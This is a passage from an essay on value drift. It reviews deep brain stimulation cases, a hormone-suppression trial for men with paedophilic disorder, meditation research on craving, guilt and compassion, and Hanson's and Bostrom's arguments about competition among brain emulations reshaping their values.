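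The documentation is poor too. We know what B-19 felt mainly from Heath and Moan, who wanted the treatment to work. Heath filmed some of his experiments, but Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain Implant Experiment Sought to Cure Homosexuality* reports that Tulane refused its author access to the films in 2005. Moan and Heath's claim to have produced heterosexual behaviour in a man they had just made euphoric is therefore weak evidence that his orientation changed.

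### A choice between mania and immobility

Deep brain stimulation, used mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, sends current from a device in the chest to electrodes implanted in the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man who had been treated this way for three years when the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help.

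Adjusting the stimulation current restored his insight and judgement but left him bedridden, and no intermediate setting avoided both the mania and the immobility. He could live in a nursing home, lucid but bedridden, or in a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to look after himself reasonably well. With the stimulation off, his doctors judged him competent to decide, and he chose the ward. They then had him legally committed, as he had asked.

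This case is the closest example in the medical literature of a person knowingly choosing his own future motivations. While lucid, the man could foresee that he would have different wishes and worse judgement, and he accepted it. Under the definition of value drift, his later wishes were not drift, because he had approved the change beforehand.

He probably did not approve of the mania itself, though, but accepted it because he wanted to be able to move. A more precise device might have let him move without the mania. His choice therefore shows how much he would give up to be able to move, but very little about how he valued his judgement when nothing else was at stake. He was also under pressure when he chose, because he could not leave his bed in the state in which he could think clearly.

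### The man who became a Johnny Cash fan

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports a smaller, unintended change. Mr B., a 59-year-old Dutchman, had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. Within about six months, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). His anxiety and depression also eased. He felt calm and assertive, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

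About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never cared much about music, and his taste had stayed the same for decades: Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. He now bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years without tiring of it. But when the stimulator's battery ran down, he stopped listening to Cash without noticing and went back to his old favourites.

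Mantione and colleagues do not think Mr B. had simply acquired a new obsession, because he enjoyed the music and felt no anxiety if someone prevented him from listening. They suggest that stimulation may have altered how his brain responds to rhythm and tone, or that it may have made him more confident and the songs suited his new picture of himself. He said that listening made him feel like the hero of a film.

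On either explanation, the electrodes changed what Mr B. found rewarding, and he came to prefer Johnny Cash because a Cash song happened to come on the radio. Someone who edited one general feature of her motivation might likewise come to want, through ordinary experience, something she had never considered. Mr B.'s old taste came back whenever the current stopped, so the stimulation overrode it without removing it. This is only one patient, however, and the evidence would be stronger if his doctors had switched the device off without telling him and recorded what he played.

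Other drives may shift in the same way. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes a woman with the same disorder who gave up smoking and lost weight after stimulation of the nucleus accumbens. It was unclear whether the stimulation directly caused these changes, but the case encouraged researchers to try the treatment on eight people addicted to heroin.

### Which self should decide?

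Mr B. would choose different records with the current on than with it off. When the decision concerns surgery instead of music, doctors need to know which preference to follow. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways a stimulator can interfere with decisions. It can give or take away a person's capacity to decide, as it did with the manic patient. It can also leave a person competent in both states but with a different preference in each.

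If a patient is competent in only one state, that is a good reason to listen to her in that state. Meier and D'Sa recommend changing the state of a patient's stimulator at least once before concluding that she cannot decide. The harder problem is a patient who fully understands her options in both states but prefers a different one in each. They illustrate it with an invented patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, she is low in mood and prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a demanding operation that might remove the cancer.

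Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to proceed. The table applies them to Ruth, on the assumption that she usually keeps the device on and that her doctors first asked her while it was on.

| Strategy | What happens to Ruth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the preference from the usual state | She has the simple operation | Her usual state may change after the operation |
| Follow the latest decision | She has the demanding operation | The latest state may be one she is rarely in |
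| Follow the earliest decision | She has the simple operation | She has had the least time to think |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | She reconsiders, perhaps several times | She is always in one state or the other when she judges |
| Redesign the options until she chooses the same one in both states | She may get a different treatment plan | Medicine may offer no such plan |

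Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the two states, because they think doing so would require a theory of the authentic self. They reject the assumption that the state without the device must be the authentic one. A stimulator can become part of a person's identity over time, and they allow that the patient's authentic preferences may sometimes be the ones she expresses while it is on. For example, without stimulation Mr B. had an illness that had ruled his life since his early teens, and it is not obvious why his preferences in that state should take priority.

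Following the preferences a person has in her usual state looks sensible for patients but would work badly for an editable mind, because the rule would approve any edit that lasted long enough to become the usual state. Showing her the reasons she gave in the other state avoids this problem, at least if those reasons are on record and she can move between the two states. Meier and D'Sa warn that after a full round of this she may still disagree with herself and have no neutral position from which to decide.

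A person may also misjudge her own state. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two Parkinson's patients whose movement improved dramatically and who complained of no side effects. Their families, however, reported that they had developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, and adjusting the stimulation current resolved it.

In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of the treatment, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) put less weight on whether someone's identity has changed, since divorce and bereavement change people too, than on whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. They note that recovering from a disorder that had distorted someone's identity might be a benefit. Their question suits Mr B., who welcomed "Mr.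 B. II", but is less useful for the two hypomanic patients, who would presumably have called their new mood liberating.

All these patients also depended on someone else to adjust the device. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that a patient can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist at any moment but has much less control over a stimulator. The patients mostly chose between settings that a doctor offered.

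### Men who asked for a weaker drive

Some people seek help to weaken a drive they do not want. In *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020) recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder through a Swedish telephone helpline for unwanted sexuality. Half received injections of degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that cuts testosterone to castration levels within three days, and half a placebo. Neither the men nor their assessors knew who had received the drug.

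The researchers assembled their own risk scale for the trial, from 0 to 15, because no validated measure exists for people without a conviction. After two weeks the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on the placebo, a drop 1.8 points larger on the drug. By ten weeks the difference was 2.2 points. The drug clearly reduced sexual preoccupation and the symptoms of the disorder itself. It made no clear difference to empathy, self-control or the men's own estimate of what they would do if they could not be caught.

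In a later analysis, *Effects of Testosterone Suppression on Desire, Hypersexuality, and Sexual Interest in Children*, Landgren, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that after ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men on degarelix reported no further sexual interest in children, compared with 3 of the 26 on the placebo. These are self-reports, and men in treatment have obvious reasons to say that such an interest has gone. The trial gave participants anonymous identification numbers partly to make it easier to answer honestly.

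The researchers also asked the men whether they wanted more injections to keep the effects. Psychiatric News' *Fast-Acting Hormone Suppressor May Help Men With Pedophilic Disorder* quotes them as saying that 58 per cent of those assigned to degarelix did. The same proportion reported no further sexual interest in children, but these were not necessarily the same men.

So among men who had asked for help with a drive, a majority, though not an overwhelming one, wanted to keep suppressing it once they knew what that was like. The rest cannot be counted as willing addicts who missed their attraction to children, because degarelix lowers sexual desire in general. Only two of the 26 men who received it were attracted exclusively to prepubescent children, so most of the others could also lose desires they might have wanted to keep. In interviews, 20 of the 26 described positive effects on their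 sexuality, but 23 described unwanted effects on their bodies. Two men on degarelix went into hospital with suicidal thoughts. *The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management*, a review, notes that a later comparison found no statistically significant difference in suicidality between the groups, but with 26 men in each, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

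The 58 per cent were also only stating a wish, but their answers are better evidence than guesses about an imaginary drug because the men had already felt the effects. A ten-week trial cannot show how many would keep having the injections for years.

### What healthy people say they would refuse

Patients like these had something to escape from, but in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own minds. Across four studies, people were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

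Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking of all 19 traits. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked as the least fundamental, followed by ability in foreign languages and mathematics. Motivation, mood, self-confidence and empathy ranked among the most fundamental, and kindness ranked highest. Memory for events in one's own life, which many philosophers have put at the centre of personal identity, ranked only sixth from the bottom. People's most common stated reason for refusing was a concern about authenticity.

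The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols reached a similar result in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). Over five experiments, people judged that a change in someone's moral traits would alter who that person was more than a change in memory, perception or other mental abilities. This supports the top of the ranking by Riis and colleagues, but the experiments measured judgments about identity, not willingness to change. Someone might refuse a pill that made her cruel and accept one that made her kinder, even if she thought both would change who she was.

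In *Volitional Personality Trait Change* (2015), Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed volunteers through two 16-week studies. Earlier research had found that most people said they would like to change their personality traits. Volunteers who began by wanting more of a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report modest growth in it, and their accounts of their daily behaviour shifted too. Because they were reporting on themselves, their hope of changing may account for some of the growth.

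In the surveys, people say they would like to be more outgoing but would not take a pill for social comfort, perhaps because they object to the method rather than the result. A woman who makes herself talk to strangers every week can regard her new ease as her own work, but she may see the same ease from a pill as something that happened to her. Ammann's contrast between Daniel, who learned to love jazz at concerts, and Elsa, whom a cult manipulated into loving it, depends on a similar idea about who directs the change.

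### Do refusals predict behaviour?

Riis and colleagues' own results give the best reason to doubt that people would refuse to change their fundamental traits in practice. When an advertisement described a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in improving a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones, even though the drug was supposed to do the same thing either way. If a slogan can overcome this reluctance in a survey, a persuasive doctor or a friend's good experience could probably overcome it in life. People's moral view of an enhancement also strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it.

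People already alter some of the traits they say they are reluctant to enhance. Many drink alcohol to feel at ease with strangers, although social comfort ranks high among the traits people are reluctant to improve with a drug. Millions take antidepressants that alter mood, which ranks even higher. Mr B. accepted a device that changed his mood and self-confidence, and described the result as an improvement.

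Drinkers expect to be themselves again in the morning, and patients usually see treatment as a way of getting back to themselves, so both can change a fundamental trait without thinking they are becoming someone else. The people surveyed had no illness to recover from. Their refusals may therefore still predict fairly well how healthy people would respond to a permanent edit that they saw as a change of self, but may predict poorly how they would respond to a temporary edit or one they saw as a cure. No experiment has tested this by offering healthy people a lasting change in kindness or empathy.

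The patients' choices have the opposite weakness. They had real consequences, but the Parkinson's patient was choosing between two kinds of confinement, and the men in the degarelix trial had sought help for an attraction that could lead to grave harm. These choices show that people will accept large changes in their motivations to escape something worse. They are a poor guide to what people would do if they could change their drives and nothing was wrong.

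A refusal can also be undone indirectly. Someone who would never change her kindness might still agree to have her anxiety or low mood treated. If the treatment changed how much other people's troubles upset her, she would value her kindness differently in any later decision about it. Mr B. agreed to treatment for his obsessions, and half a year later his taste in music changed, which no one had asked him about.

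## Contemplative training and the reshaping of desire

Meditation can change what people want without drugs or electrodes. It works slowly, and practitioners can usually stop at any time. Buddhist traditions teach it as part of a path that aims to end craving, so their teachers have long had to explain which desires should remain once craving is gone.

### Craving and the wish to act

In the Pali texts of early Buddhism, the Buddha traces suffering to *taṇhā* (craving, literally "thirst"). People crave pleasure, continued existence and sometimes an end to existence, and getting what they want relieves the craving only briefly.

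*Chanda* is a broader word for wanting to do something. It can be harmful, and Buddhist teachers count *kāmacchanda*, the desire for sensual pleasure, among the main hindrances to meditation. But it also covers desires they regard as wholesome, such as the wish to help a neighbour, to learn something or to meditate, and someone without any chanda would never begin the training.

In one Pali dialogue, a brahmin objects that nobody could give up desire by means of desire, because the task would never end. The monk Ānanda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether the wish went away once he arrived. The brahmin says yes to both. Ānanda replies that the wish for liberation works the same way. It motivates a person through the training and ends when she is liberated, unlike a smoker's craving, which returns an hour after each cigarette.

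The Buddhist distinction between chanda and craving doesn't match Frankfurt's division between first-order and second-order desires. If a smoker's wish to be rid of her craving leads her to practise patiently, a Buddhist teacher would probably call that wish chanda. If, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she hates the urge and cannot bear to feel it, many modern teachers would call the hatred a second craving, for the urge to disappear.

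The traditions therefore claim that a person can lose craving and still care about things, perhaps more than before. If they are right, some values can persist without the drives that usually accompany them.

### Noticing an urge without acting on it

According to the traditional analysis, contact with an object produces a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, the feeling leads to craving, and craving leads to clinging. Meditators try to break the sequence between feeling and craving by watching the feeling arise and pass. Modern stop-smoking programmes use a similar idea. *Mindfulness-Based Smoking Cessation Enhanced With Mobile Technology (iQuit Mindfully)* describes mindfulness as observing thoughts and emotions without judging them, reacting to them or trying to change them. A smoker who has learned this pays attention to how an urge feels and waits, without arguing with it or looking for a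 distraction.

Learning theory offers one explanation of why this might work. Smoking relieves the urge that a cue sets off, and the relief strengthens the link between the cue and the cigarette. In a simple model, the strength of the link moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 whenever smoking follows the cue, and the same fraction of the way towards 0 whenever it doesn't. Suppose the fraction is a tenth, the link starts at 1, and the cue is a cup of coffee. If the smoker drinks her coffee and lets the urge pass each time, the link falls to 0.9 after one cup, about 0.48 after seven and about 0.1 after 22. If she gives up coffee instead, she avoids the urge, but the link is still at 1 when she next has a cup.

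Real habits are harder to remove than the model implies. In animal experiments, a response that has faded in this way often returns after a rest or in a new place, which suggests that the animal has learned to hold the response back without losing the old link. A smoker who has sat through a hundred urges in her own kitchen might still want a cigarette at a wedding, in which case meditation would have overridden the craving without removing it.

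Judson Brewer and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned adults with nicotine dependence to four weeks of group mindfulness training or to the American Lung Association's programme of cognitive behaviour therapy. *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt* reports that at four months, 31 per cent of the mindfulness group had not smoked in the previous week, compared with 6 per cent of the therapy group. In a separate trial, a mindfulness app for smokers did no better than a control app that only recorded people's smoking and related symptoms. After six months, 10 per cent of the mindfulness group and 12 per cent of the control group were abstinent, and both groups smoked fewer cigarettes a day than before. The control app may have taught some of the same skill, since people who record their smoking several times a day are also noticing it.

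An earlier analysis of several randomised trials, cited in the trial of iQuit Mindfully, found that 25.2 per cent of people who received mindfulness training stayed abstinent from smoking for more than four months, compared with 13.6 per cent of those who received usual care. But usual care may involve less time and attention from staff. Davis, Mills and colleagues (2013), in *Pilot randomized trial on mindfulness training for smokers*, made a fairer comparison by giving their control group a programme of equal length and intensity, with daily walks in place of meditation. Treatments labelled "mindfulness" also vary widely, and those in Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2022), *Mindfulness for smoking cessation*, include yoga and training in tolerating distress. The evidence that mindfulness helps people quit is mixed, but the evidence that it helps them smoke less is somewhat stronger.

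Quit rates also cannot show that the link between cues and smoking has weakened, because people might have quit for the sake of the group or their teacher. Researchers would need to record both urges and cigarettes smoked, and check whether an urge of the same strength less often leads to smoking after training.

The smokers in these programmes had agreed to try to quit. Mindfulness training takes effort each time an urge arises, and someone who does not want to lose a drive has little reason to make that effort. Semaglutide, by contrast, weakened craving for alcohol in people who were not trying to drink less. A person's second-order desires therefore probably have more influence over what meditation changes than over what a drug changes.

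### Training attention and training compassion

The ReSource Project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, tested whether training could strengthen a motive that most people already approve of. It recruited 332 adults aged 20 to 55. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the project separated practices that other programmes blend. It had three modules, each lasting three months:

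- Presence trained attention to the breath and body.
- Affect trained care, gratitude and compassion, mainly through loving-kindness meditation, in which people wish others well. In a daily exercise, partners took turns describing a difficult moment and one they were grateful for.
- Perspective trained people to observe their own thoughts and to work out what others were thinking.

Each module began with a three-day retreat and continued with weekly classes and daily practice at home. Two groups of about 80 people took all three modules, starting with Presence and then taking the others in opposite orders. A third group of 81 took only Affect, and 90 people took the tests without any training.

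Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020), in *Differential benefits of mental training types*, showed participants short videos of people talking about their lives and asked how much compassion they felt. Ratings rose more during Affect than during the other modules or without training. They rose most in the group that took Affect straight after Presence, by 0.68 standard deviations more than in the untrained group. The other two groups' advantages over the untrained group were 0.13 and 0.22, which could be due to chance. After Presence, people made fewer errors on a difficult attention test, but they did not clearly improve on the main measure, which combined accuracy with speed.

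A higher rating might mean that someone feels more compassion or that she has learned to report more of it. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, therefore also tested behaviour by asking participants to share money with strangers, decide how much of 50 euros to give to charity, and choose whether to help another player in a computer game at some disadvantage to themselves. Only the Affect training raised the combined score for altruistic behaviour. The increase was 0.3 standard deviations larger than in the untrained group, a small to medium effect.

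Yet participants described themselves as more helpful and generous after every module, including the ones that had not changed their behaviour. Changes in these self-descriptions were almost uncorrelated with changes in generous behaviour (−0.02). Böckler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have wanted to make a good impression. Meditators are therefore likely to say that practice has made them kinder, whether or not it has.

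In the untrained group, the correlation between people's earlier and later descriptions of their own generosity was 0.80 over nine months, but for altruistic behaviour it was only 0.48. Behavioural tests are noisier than questionnaires, which explains part of the gap. Even so, people's accounts of their values may be steadier than the choices they make, and psychologists use questionnaires that collect such accounts to show that adult values are stable.

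The project's design leaves some doubt about the cause of the gain. The researchers matched the groups on age, income, intelligence and personality instead of assigning people purely at random, and they recruited the Affect-only group about a year after the first participants. The untrained group had no classes or teachers, although that cannot explain why Affect raised altruism relative to this group while Presence and Perspective did not. The gain may also be short-lived, since altruism did not rise significantly over the nine months in the group that finished with Perspective.

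### Less guilt and fewer amends

Meditation weakens some feelings that help people act on their values. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments with more than 1,400 people. In one, participants wrote about either the previous day or something that had made them feel guilty, then listened to an eight-minute recording that told them either to focus on their breathing or to let their minds wander. Those who focused on their breathing felt less guilty, whichever topic they had written about.

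In two other experiments, all participants wrote about a time they had wronged someone, then divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. According to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022), those who had meditated gave about 17 per cent less to the person they had wronged, and their reduced guilt explained the difference.

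The meditators may have cared about that person as much as before. Guilt is unpleasant, and it pushes people to make amends they might otherwise put off. Without guilt, the same value could produce less action. A mind that deleted its painful drives might likewise keep all its values and act on them less. It might not notice the change, because the guilt that would have drawn attention to it would be gone.

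These experiments tested how one recording affected an imaginary gift, and other results are less consistent. Schindler's *Seedcorn Grant Report* describes five studies on whether mindfulness weakens people's moral reactions to harm. Three found no clear effect, but the five combined showed a small to medium effect. In the ReSource Project, three months of attention training did not make people less generous, but none of the tests involved making up for something they had done.

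Hafenbrack and colleagues also compared focused breathing with loving-kindness meditation. People who practised loving-kindness had stronger intentions to contact, apologise to and make up with the person they had wronged, because they felt more love and thought more about others. The experiment had no non-meditating control group, so it cannot show whether loving-kindness makes people more willing to apologise than they would be without meditating. It does suggest that people can lose some guilt and still want to repair the harm, if another motive replaces the guilt.

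Buddhist teachers would agree that attention alone is not enough. They teach meditation alongside rules about how to treat others, and they regard moral shame and the fear of doing wrong as wholesome feelings. Hafenbrack told PsyPost (*Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors*, 2022) that modern versions of the practice had toned down or removed much of this ethical teaching. Participants in the fieldwork study *Mindfulness-based interventions* complained that meditation in the West lacks a clear purpose. One said that it is not "a tool to make yourself comfortable or blissed out". A smoker can use the same meditation technique to give up cigarettes or to stop worrying about the money she owes her sister.

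### Lost motivation in experienced meditators

No trial has randomly assigned people to meditate for decades, so researchers have to study people who chose to practise and did not give up. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) point out that this can leave out the people who had the worst experiences. They cite a 1992 study by Shapiro in which 7.4 per cent of the meditators on an intensive retreat stopped because of adverse effects. If only 5 per cent of practitioners gave up each year, 36 per cent of beginners would remain after twenty years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A study of those who remained would miss anyone who left because they disliked what was happening to their motivations.

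Unlike most researchers, Lindahl and colleagues looked for meditators who had experienced difficulties. They interviewed 60 Western Buddhists from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions, of whom 43 per cent had meditated for more than 10,000 hours and 60 per cent were meditation teachers. Seventy-eight per cent reported changes in their motivation or goals, often along with changes in their worldview or relationships. Eighteen per cent, or 11 people, had lost interest in things they used to enjoy or lost the will to pursue goals. Seventeen per cent felt fewer or weaker emotions.

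These percentages do not apply to meditators in general, because the researchers chose people who had difficulties and excluded four who reported none. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* describes a survey of 342 meditators in which 25.4 per cent reported unwanted effects, most of them temporary.

Practitioners treated the loss of interest or will as an impairment, which suggests that some of their old standards survived it. Someone who no longer enjoys seeing her friends, for example, may be alarmed by the change because she still believes that friendship matters. But participants were 36 on average when their difficulties began and 49 when they were interviewed, so they may have been judging the loss by standards they had recovered later.

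About 60 per cent of the meditators said their difficulties eased when they meditated less, and a similar share said the difficulties returned when they resumed practice. This resembles the way people regain weight after they stop taking semaglutide. For some meditators, ordinary motivation may therefore return when they stop practising. For others the return was slow, as symptoms typically lasted one to three years and sometimes more than ten.

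*I was trying to save the world* (2025), a later paper from the same project, examines delusion-like ideas among Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation. In the original interviews, 47 per cent described beliefs that they or people around them considered delusional, irrational or paranormal. A meditator who becomes convinced that she has to save the world acquires an urgent new goal, but her values may not have changed. If she always cared about other people, the goal may disappear with the belief, as the wish for the yellow box does in Ammann's example.

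### Monks who fear the end of the self

A person may sincerely endorse losing a drive and still have it. Buddhists traditionally hold that nobody has a lasting self, and that people who understand this have no reason to fear death. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Buddhists in India and Bhutan, Hindus in India, and Americans.

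The monastics accepted the doctrine that there is no lasting self. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 how similar their future selves would be to their present selves, they gave an average of 6, compared with 79 for Americans. All the monastics gave zero for five years ahead. Ninety-five per cent said that they used the doctrine to cope with the thought of death.

The monastics' fear that death would destroy the self averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 to 3.6 in the other groups. Thirty senior Tibetan scholars, answering as they thought a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.2. The monastics did not fear death more than most other groups overall, because the overall measure also covers other fears, such as leaving one's family behind.

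Nichols and colleagues then asked people to imagine having six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could take it or let it go to a stranger with the same illness. Seventy-two per cent of the monastics said they would keep the medicine even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years, compared with 26 to 34 per cent of the Hindus and Americans. The monastics may have thought that their own lives would do more good than a stranger's, or they may have answered more honestly. People who fear annihilation might also be more likely to enter or stay in a monastery.

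The researchers suspect that memory keeps the fear alive. Someone who remembers a first kiss feels like the same person who had it, whatever they believe about the self. The researchers note that Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self, which argument can remove, and an innate grasping at the self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. The results therefore suggest that accepting a doctrine does not remove a deep drive, but they do not show whether decades of meditation could. The monastics resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that their unwanted motivation is a fear instead of a craving.

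### Vows, teachers and communities

Monasteries use shared rules as well as meditation to keep people's motivations steady. Theravāda monks follow 227 rules. Every fortnight they confess any breaches, then gather to hear the rules recited. By staying silent, a monk declares that he has kept them. If his resolve has weakened, he hears again what he promised, among people who promised the same. The recitation renews his values roughly as returning hunger renews his appetite, but only while he stays in the order. Monks may leave, and in Thailand many men ordain for just a few weeks or months.

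This support can also do harm. Two of the practitioners whom Lindahl and colleagues interviewed had obsessive, repetitive thoughts about whether they were behaving ethically, a problem that arose mainly in monasteries. Ninety-seven per cent of the practitioners said that their relationship with a teacher had influenced their difficulties. Supportive, understanding teachers helped, while absent or unsympathetic ones made the difficulties worse. About three-quarters of practitioners were already working with a teacher when their difficulties began, so having one did not reliably prevent them.

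In the survey of 342 meditators, unwanted effects were more likely when people practised alone than in a group. Company might protect people, but unwanted effects also became more likely as sessions grew longer, and people who meditate alone may sit for longer. Company might also help explain why the smoking trial of in-person mindfulness classes had an impressive result and the trial of an app had a disappointing one. But the two trials also had different control groups, so the contrast is only suggestive.

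Teachers also decide what counts as a problem. *Progress or Pathology?* describes how Buddhist communities often treat some distressing experiences as a normal part of the path. If a student stops caring about her career, her teacher might say she is making progress while her doctor might say she is depressed. If she trusts the teacher and keeps practising, she may get through a difficult stage or become worse.

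A community may also stabilise its own values in a person instead of the ones she arrived with. Someone who takes up meditation to sleep better might go on a retreat, then take a vow, and years later become a nun. Like Gandhi with his pills, she could end up with a life her earlier self would have refused, but unlike him, she might have gained something that self could not yet appreciate, as Callard's aspiring lovers of haute cuisine do. Ammann's test is whether she could have stopped at any point, which depends partly on how the community treats people who leave.

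Former monks who still meditate could help to separate the effects of meditation from the effects of the institution. Researchers could ask novices about their values when they ordain and every few years afterward, including those who leave. If former monks who still meditate kept the values they held at ordination, meditation would seem to be the main source of stability. If their values drifted while those of the monks who stayed did not, the vows and the company of other monks would look more important, although monks whose values had already begun to change would be the most likely to leave.

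## Brain emulations: drift, selection and stored values

Monks, patients and smokers all have bodies that can bring an old drive back, whereas an emulation would have only software. It would start with the appetites, affections and principles of the person whose brain it copied, and whoever controlled the computer could then change them. This makes it the clearest test of how far human values depend on a human body. People could also compare an emulation with the person it came from to see whether its values had changed. If an AI system trained on human writing wanted something strange, they might not be able to tell whether its values had changed or had been strange from the start.

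No human emulation exists to observe, so writers on the subject have to reason from economics, evolution and computer science. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected that a copy would probably go mad or attempt suicide if it got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. A working emulation would therefore need software that did the job of at least some of the body's chemistry. If that software imitated leptin, it would still help hold the emulation's appetite steady, but it could be edited.

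Some people doubt that an emulation would have values at all. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson, in his later work, tacitly assumes emulations are as human as anyone else. In the 1994 essay, Hanson relies on the weaker claim that an accurate copy of a brain must act as if it has feelings because the original does. This is enough to predict what emulations would choose, but if they felt nothing, a world full of them might contain nobody who cared about anything.

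### Competition over which minds to copy

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. The copy would need no childhood or training and could start earning at once, so lenders would have good reason to finance it. Emulations who reasoned this way would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level that any of them would accept.

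Suppose three equally good lawyers would each allow copies of themselves only above a certain wage: $50 an hour for Ana, $20 for Ben and $5 for Cleo. Copies of all three push the wage down to $50, where Ana stops. Ben stops at $20, and Cleo's copies keep increasing until the wage is $5. By then nearly every contract lawyer is a copy of Cleo. The lowest wage a lawyer will accept has fallen, on average, from $25 to about $5, although none of the three has changed their mind.

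Competition can change the values of a population of emulations even if no individual's values change. The formal models' proofs of goal preservation don't rule this out, because they concern only what a single agent does to itself. An emulation could refuse every edit and still end up in a tiny minority.

Hanson expects this selection to work much faster than natural selection in humans, because copies inherit their parent's values almost exactly and human children often don't. Investors could also look for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Someone might even try the software equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting from the same point until it worked. Hanson does not advocate this, and he suspects human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

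Hanson expects selection to favour emulations whose values earn the best long-term return on investment. Emulations that were reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and eventually so would those that copied themselves for fun. Selection would also favour a relaxed attitude to death, because an emulation that regards the deletion of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take risks that others would refuse. He thinks the wish to have children might be the hardest value to change, but children would be a poor investment when a trained adult could be copied in moments.

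Even a small taste for luxuries could be a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two families of copies start at the same size. One reinvests everything it earns and doubles every month. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and grows by 90 per cent a month. After 14 months the musical family is about half the size of its rival (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and after 28 months about a quarter. Its members love music as much as ever but make up a shrinking share of the population.

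Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a society in detail. He assumes competitive markets and little regulation. Most wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects those originals to come mostly from the world's most productive people. He thinks they would supply all the variety in values that the economy needed. Compared with people today, their copies would tend to be more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic, and more often married and religious. They would work perhaps 12 hours a day.

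Some of the change would come from circumstances instead of selection. Because emulations would be poor, Hanson expects them to move towards the values of farming societies, with more weight on honour, order, religion and work, and less on leisure, travel and variety. He does not expect them to lose any major human capacity. The brain would still be too poorly understood to reorganise, so engineers could make only a limited set of adjustments, which might weaken the inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the oldest and most entrenched features of the mind, such as those that support social life or that humans share with most mammals, to last longest.

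These predictions assume light regulation. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent unlimited copying, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. If the prediction about clans is right, much of the change in values would happen at the beginning, because a thousand exceptionally productive people do not represent humanity and everyone else's values would not enter the population.

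### What competition might remove

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) summarises a 2004 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a worse outcome. He feared that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. These would disappear even if nobody disliked them, because minds without them would do the same work using fewer resources.

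Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how people who wanted to keep their values might still lose them. Where wages barely cover the cost of computing, a family of copies that becomes less productive than its competitors cannot afford to run. If an alteration makes workers more productive but might also change their values or drive them insane, each family has to adopt it or risk being priced out by one that does. After many such alterations, the population might be one that earlier generations would have considered worthless. Unlike Gandhi, who took his pills for money he could have done without, these families would face extinction if they refused.

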